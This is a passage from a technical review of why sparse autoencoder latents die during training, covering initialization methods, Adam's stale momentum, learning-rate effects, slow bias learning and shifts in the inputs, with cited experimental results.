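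If random starting directions cause latents to be dead, better directions should reduce the number of dead latents. Wang and colleagues' Active Subspace Initialization finds the directions along which the centered activations vary most, typically the top 768 of 4,096. It projects randomly initialized decoder vectors onto the subspace spanned by these directions and uses tied initialization for the encoder. On the attention output of layer 15, with 32,768 latents and $k = 50$, the average number of dead latents fell from about 16,100 to 4.

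As a control, Wang and colleagues projected the vectors onto random subspaces, which increased the number of dead latents and worsened reconstruction. The benefit therefore comes from choosing directions in which the data vary, not just from starting in fewer dimensions. The method made little difference on the residual stream, where the variation is already spread out.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, also reduced dead latents by changing the starting directions. They trained transcoders for single MLP layers and initialized the encoder vectors along directions that the model's own neurons detect. In their usual TopK runs, many latents stayed close to their random starting directions throughout training, which helps explain why initialization has lasting effects.

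Wang and colleagues leave open whether low effective rank kills latents through optimization or through competition. The whitening experiment on Evo1 partly answers this. Spreading the variance evenly removed the deaths before any training, so optimization can't have caused them. But attention outputs are far less concentrated, and Wang and colleagues counted dead latents after training, so unequal competition at initialization may account for only some of the deaths they counted.

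Other causes also seem to contribute on attention outputs. Active Subspace Initialization did little for SAEs that started with a high L0 and lowered it gradually, including JumpReLU SAEs that followed Anthropic's January 2025 recipe. Wang and colleagues observed that latents' directions tended to drift out of the active subspace while L0 was high, so the initial alignment didn't last. A mean offset may also matter. Their SAEs started with zero biases and did not subtract the mean, and the projection removes any part of the mean outside the active subspace. Some of the method's success could therefore come from reducing this offset.

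The method also failed on the most concentrated activations, in layers with effective ranks between 3 and 31. Simon and colleagues found that keeping 768 directions in these layers did not meaningfully reduce dead latents, because one direction still dominated the others. On Evo1, the method worked only when they kept one or two directions, which forces every latent in the SAE to start on the same line or plane.

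### Whether the surviving latents are useful

A lower death rate doesn't always mean a better SAE. On the attention output of layer 7 in Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues compared three SAEs with 32,768 latents each:

| Method | Dead latents | Normalized reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 25,836 | 0.329 |
| AuxK | 98 | 0.298 |
| Active Subspace Initialization | 5,308 | 0.289 |

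AuxK left far fewer latents dead than Active Subspace Initialization but had a higher reconstruction error. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in their largest SAEs, which had up to 1 million latents, and conclude that the latents AuxK revives contribute little to reconstruction. The revived latents have some value, since AuxK still did better than the standard SAE, but counting them overstates how much the SAE has improved.

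*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) compared SAEs trained with and without whitening on two language models. With whitening, the SAEs explained about 5% less variance, possibly because they used capacity on directions that are mostly noise, but a single latent could identify a concept about 7% more accurately.

Mean-centering has the clearest benefit so far. On ESM3, Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts were reliably detected by at least one latent. A centered SAE with 2,048 latents detected 100, while an uncentered one with 8,192 latents detected 73.

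## The view that the optimizer and shifts during training silence latents

A latent that starts out alive and points in a useful direction can still die if an update pushes its pre-activation below zero on every input. It then gets no gradient, so it usually stays dead. If an update instead raises the pre-activation too much, the latent fires too strongly and later gradients correct it. Oversized updates, outdated updates and shifts in the SAE's inputs can all kill latents this way. They also affect how quickly latents that started dead come back.

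### Adam's averages while a latent is silent

Researchers usually train SAEs with Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for each weight. One tracks the gradient $g$ and the other tracks its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

At each step, Adam changes each weight by $-\eta\, m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m_t$ is a running average of the gradient, and $v_t$ is a running average of its square. (Adam also corrects both averages early in training and adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) With a steady gradient, $m_t$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{v_t}$ equals its absolute value, so the weight moves by $\eta$ per step, regardless of the gradient's size.

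While a latent is silent, its gradient is zero, so Adam's running averages of the gradient ($m$) and the squared gradient ($v$) both shrink. At the usual settings of $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $m$ loses 10% per step and is negligible after 100 steps, while $v$ loses only 0.1% per step and takes thousands of steps to fade.

This has two effects. The first is drift, in which the weights keep moving until $m$ fades. When a latent stops firing after a run of steady gradients, its weights move by about another 9 times the learning rate in the same direction. If those gradients were lowering its pre-activation, the drift pushes the pre-activation further below zero.

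The other effect is a jump when the latent fires again. Suppose both averages have decayed to zero and the latent then receives a single gradient $g$. Now $m$ is $0.1g$ and $\sqrt{v}$ is about $0.032|g|$, so the weight moves by about 3.2 times the learning rate in one step. Because $m$ takes time to fade, the weight keeps moving over the next few dozen steps, for a total of about 32 times the learning rate. The size of the gradient cancels out, so a tiny gradient moves the weight as far as a large one.

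For example, suppose an activation vector has 4,096 entries, each about 1 in size, and the learning rate is 0.00005, the default in the April 2024 recipe on the Transformer Circuits Thread. A gradient that pushes the latent's pre-activation down on that input lowers it by about 0.65 immediately and 6.5 in total. A random encoder vector of unit length gives pre-activations of around 1, so one such gradient could silence the latent on that input and similar ones.

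However, the full jump occurs only after a latent has been silent for a long time. If the latent previously received gradients of constant size at every step, $v$ takes about 7,000 silent steps to fall to the amount that one new gradient of that size adds. At 4,096 tokens per step, that is 28 million tokens, nearly three times the usual window for calling a latent dead.

### Evidence for stale momentum

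Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, named this problem stale momentum. They found it in image classifiers, not SAEs. Their classifiers had a hidden layer that kept only the $k$ most active neurons, and they trained some of them directly on the pixels of small photographs. Neurons kept dying as training went on with Adam and with RMSProp, a related optimizer that keeps only the average of squared gradients, but not with plain gradient descent. An ordinary ReLU network also lost up to 95% of its neurons with Adam or RMSProp, and none with gradient descent, with or without momentum.

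RMSProp helps separate the two effects. It doesn't move silent neurons at all, yet it still killed neurons. Gradient descent with momentum does move silent neurons, but it did less harm than Adam or RMSProp. Bricken and colleagues logged the updates to individual neurons and saw spikes when a neuron fired again after a long silence. They concluded that these jumps probably kill more neurons than the drift.

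Under Adam's equations, a silent latent's momentum decays, but Wang and colleagues later cited this work for the claim that it "continues to accumulate". The jump happens because $v$ has shrunk and takes in only 0.1% of the new squared gradient. Bricken and colleagues' original explanation mistakenly attributes the jump to the denominator "staying large for much longer", which would make the step smaller.

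The classifier results may overstate the risk for SAEs. When the classifiers took embeddings from a trained network as input instead of raw pixels, Adam and RMSProp left no dead neurons during pretraining. SAEs also take a trained network's activations as input, so this is probably the closer comparison.

The main evidence from SAEs comes from Wang and colleagues, who tried SparseAdam, a version of Adam that updates a latent's weights and running averages only when that latent receives a gradient. In SAEs with 1 million latents trained on attention outputs, they reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1% by combining SparseAdam with Active Subspace Initialization, which starts latents in high-variance directions. With ordinary Adam, the same initialization left many latents dead at this scale, more than AuxK did. SparseAdam therefore seems to prevent many dead latents when the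 initial directions are good.

The effect of SparseAdam alone is unknown, because Wang and colleagues describe no run that pairs it with standard initialization. They also tuned the learning rates separately, choosing 0.00006 for SparseAdam and 0.00004 for Adam, so the optimizer was not the only difference.

SparseAdam keeps $v$ from shrinking while a latent is silent, so each gradient moves a rarely firing latent less far than it would under Adam, similar to the effect of a lower learning rate. It also preserves $m$, so old gradients still have 90% of the weight in the first step after the silence. If SparseAdam works, it therefore probably doesn't do so by discarding outdated information.

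The size of this difference depends on the SAE's width. If a latent receives gradients at random on a fraction $p$ of steps, $v$ averages about $p\,g^2$, and under Adam each gradient moves a weight by roughly $1/\sqrt{p}$ learning rates in total. Wang and colleagues used 50 active latents per token and 4,096 tokens per step. With 32,768 latents, the average latent fires about six times per step, so Adam and SparseAdam should behave almost identically. With 1 million, it fires about once every five steps, and each gradient moves its weights by about 2.2 learning rates under Adam. Latents that fire less often than average move further per gradient. Stale averages could help explain why wider SAEs have more dead latents, although competition would produce the same trend.

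Everett and Paquette (2026), in *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions*, analyzed the drift mathematically for gradient descent with momentum in a model of word embeddings, where a word's vector receives a gradient only when the word appears. Between appearances, momentum's average of past gradients decays and the vector drifts along those old gradients. They proved that momentum never lowers the highest stable learning rate in their least-squares model. When learning is slow compared with the momentum's memory, training behaves as if there were no momentum.

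This supports the idea that drift alone does little damage, but Everett and Paquette's model differs from an SAE in two important ways. It has no average of squared gradients, so it can't produce Adam's jump. Also, a word's vector doesn't affect whether the word appears, whereas a latent's weights affect whether it fires, so no update in the model can stop a word from receiving future gradients.

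Changing $\beta_1$ also mainly affects the drift. Setting it to zero removes the drift, but a gradient after a long silence still moves the weight by about 32 times the learning rate, now in a single step. In February 2024, Anthropic's list of improvements to SAE training included advice on $\beta_1$. Other researchers who tried ideas from the list set $\beta_1$ to zero and reported informally that this sometimes helped and sometimes made no difference. In March, Anthropic's researchers wrote that several of their earlier improvements no longer helped after other changes and bug fixes, and they marked their February advice on $\beta_1$ as out of date. Their April recipe, which left few latents dead, went back to 0.9. These mixed results would be expected if drift is a minor cause.

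Practitioners have also informally reported fixing dead latents by switching to the Muon or Signum optimizer. Neither keeps an average of squared gradients, so neither has Adam's jump. But Signum uses only the sign of $m$, so a silent latent keeps taking full-size steps in its last direction even when $m$ is tiny. If this drift killed many latents, Signum should make the problem worse.

### Learning rate and overshoot

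A high learning rate can also make ordinary Adam steps large enough to silence latents that have been firing. In the example with 4,096 entries, an ordinary step at a learning rate of 0.00005 changes the pre-activation by about 0.2. At 0.001, it changes by about 4, which is enough to silence many latents in one step.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Simon and colleagues write that learning rate alone raised the share of dead latents from near zero to over 90% on synthetic activations, regardless of preprocessing. But according to the caption of the figure they cite, SAEs with mean-centering stayed below 6% dead across learning rates spanning two orders of magnitude, while uncentered SAEs had more than 84% dead at all but the highest rate. Because the text and caption conflict, the experiment can't establish that a high learning rate kills latents in an SAE that starts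 out healthy.

Their other results suggest that learning rate matters most when the activations have a large mean. On real activations, death rates varied widely with the learning rate in uncentered SAEs but stayed low in centered ones. In the synthetic experiments, high learning rates pushed more live latents below zero as the SAE adjusted to the mean, and very low learning rates pushed fewer.

A low learning rate can also leave units dead. In Bricken and colleagues' classifiers, all neurons could learn at first and only later had to compete for the top $k$ places. With plain gradient descent at too low a rate, many neurons were still too far from the data when competition began, and they died.

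### Why training is slow to repair a bad start

The frozen-bias experiment described earlier showed that dead-by-ReLU latents revive only as the shared bias learns the mean.

In the synthetic experiments of Simon and colleagues, the bias learned more slowly when the outlier severity ($\gamma$) was higher:

| γ | Training steps | Share of the mean the bias has learned |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | 200,000 | about 99% |
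| 20 | 2 million | about 90% |
| 30 or more | 2 million | 50–70% |

When $\gamma$ was 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps, or about 8 billion training examples. These SAEs had only 100 latents and 50-dimensional inputs, so the exact times may not apply to larger SAEs.

Part of the delay comes from how far the bias has to move. A live latent can adjust to a large mean with a small change to its encoder vector, because the input multiplies that change. Changes to the bias aren't multiplied, so it must move the whole distance. To test whether gradient size alone explained the difference, Simon and colleagues used SignSGD, which moves every parameter by the same amount at each step. Live latents learned to reproduce the mean within a few thousand steps for every mean length tested. In 1 million steps, the bias learned about 60% of a mean of length 10 and almost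 none of a mean of length 200 or more.

Live latents also slow the bias's learning. Once they reproduce the mean, the residual error no longer points consistently in the mean's direction, so the bias loses most of its gradient. When Simon and colleagues froze everything except the bias at $\gamma = 20$, the bias learned about 99% of the mean in 120,000 steps. With the latents training alongside it, the bias had learned only about 87% after 1 million steps.

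$\gamma$ determines how many latents start dead, while the absolute length of the mean affects how long they stay dead. The activations of AlphaFold3 and of layer 9 of ESM3 have about the same $\gamma$, and SAEs trained on them start with about the same share of dead latents. But the mean has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and only about 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead on AlphaFold3, compared with 83% on ESM3. The two models differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with the synthetic experiments.

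The bias can be slow to learn the mean. At a learning rate of 0.001, the highest that Simon and colleagues tried on real activations, Adam moves each entry of the bias by roughly 100 in 100,000 steps. AlphaFold3's activations have 384 entries, so even if every entry moved steadily in the right direction, the bias would cover a distance of only about 2,000 out of the 80,000 needed to reach the mean. In practice, it had learned less than 0.3% of the mean after 100,000 steps.

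Meanwhile, some live latents fall below zero as they shrink, and more do so when $\gamma$ is high. This hardly happened at $\gamma = 8$. At $\gamma = 14$, the share of dead-by-TopK latents fell by 52 percentage points during this phase, while the share of dead-by-ReLU latents rose by 15. At $\gamma = 30$, the first share fell by 32 points and the second rose by 31, so the total share of dead latents barely changed even though many latents were changing state.

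AuxK mainly prevents these new deaths. It gives dead-by-TopK latents a gradient, which helps them stay above zero as the others shrink. It prevented nearly all new dead-by-ReLU latents up to a $\gamma$ of about 20, but almost none by 30. Because AuxK applies a ReLU before computing its loss, it doesn't help latents whose pre-activations are already negative on every input. It also didn't make the bias learn faster at any $\gamma$ tested. Ghost gradients reach negative pre-activations, but Simon and colleagues suspect that the signal is too weak to help when the pre-activation is far below zero. At −10, the exponential that scales the signal is about 0.00005.

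This explains why AuxK often reduces the number of dead latents without eliminating them. On layer 24 of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of training without AuxK and about 25% with it. Its limit at high $\gamma$ is less clear, because in one synthetic experiment at $\gamma = 40$ it brought the number of dead latents close to zero, though only after about 800,000 steps.

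### Shifts in the inputs, the latents and the data

The model that supplies an SAE's training activations is usually frozen, so their distribution doesn't change during training. The encoder's input can still change, because it is $x - b$ and the shared bias $b$ is updated. If $b$ changes by $\Delta b$, the pre-activation of latent $i$, with encoder weights $w_i$, changes by $-w_i \cdot \Delta b$ on every input. As $b$ moves toward the mean activation, pre-activations rise toward zero for latents whose weights point away from the mean and fall for latents whose weights point along it.

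The same bias movement that revives some latents can therefore kill others. In the synthetic experiments, when the bias was frozen, fewer latents became dead-by-ReLU early in training, and those that fell stopped near zero. When the bias moved, they kept falling, which made them slower to revive. Simon and colleagues consider this a secondary cause, behind the shrinking of live latents.

Latents can also drift away from useful directions. This happened in SAEs that Wang and colleagues started with a high L0, around half the number of dimensions. This may be because, with so many latents firing, the SAE already reconstructs the main directions well, so the remaining error pulls latents toward minor ones. When L0 falls, those latents can no longer compete.

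Wang and colleagues recommend training on only the high-variance directions until L0 reaches its target, which would keep latents from leaving those directions. But a high initial L0 isn't always harmful. Bricken and colleagues started with every neuron active so that all of them could move toward the data before competition began, and some practitioners informally report that gradually lowering $k$ fixed their dead latents. A high-L0 phase may help latents that start in poor directions but undo the advantage of those that start in good ones.

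Finally, the data could change during training. Activations from the same document are highly correlated, so a poorly shuffled dataset gives the SAE long runs of similar inputs. Wang and colleagues shuffle activations in a buffer for this reason, but they don't report how many latents die without shuffling. The distribution of activations would also shift if the source model were still training.

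The closest evidence again comes from image classifiers. Bricken and colleagues found many dead neurons when they trained a TopK layer together with the network that fed it, and more when $k$ was smaller. They suspected the changing inputs. With a frozen network, they could avoid dead neurons within a few epochs. The experiments were not matched, and the counts from joint training include neurons that were silent only on the validation images.

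The idea that changing data kills SAE latents is a conjecture. A latent whose subject disappears from the data for a while can fire again when the subject returns, because its weights barely change. It would die only if something else changed in the meantime, such as the shared bias or the latents competing with it, or if Adam's shrunken averages made its first update too large. Training two SAEs on the same activations, one with thorough shuffling and one in document order, would show how much changing data matters.
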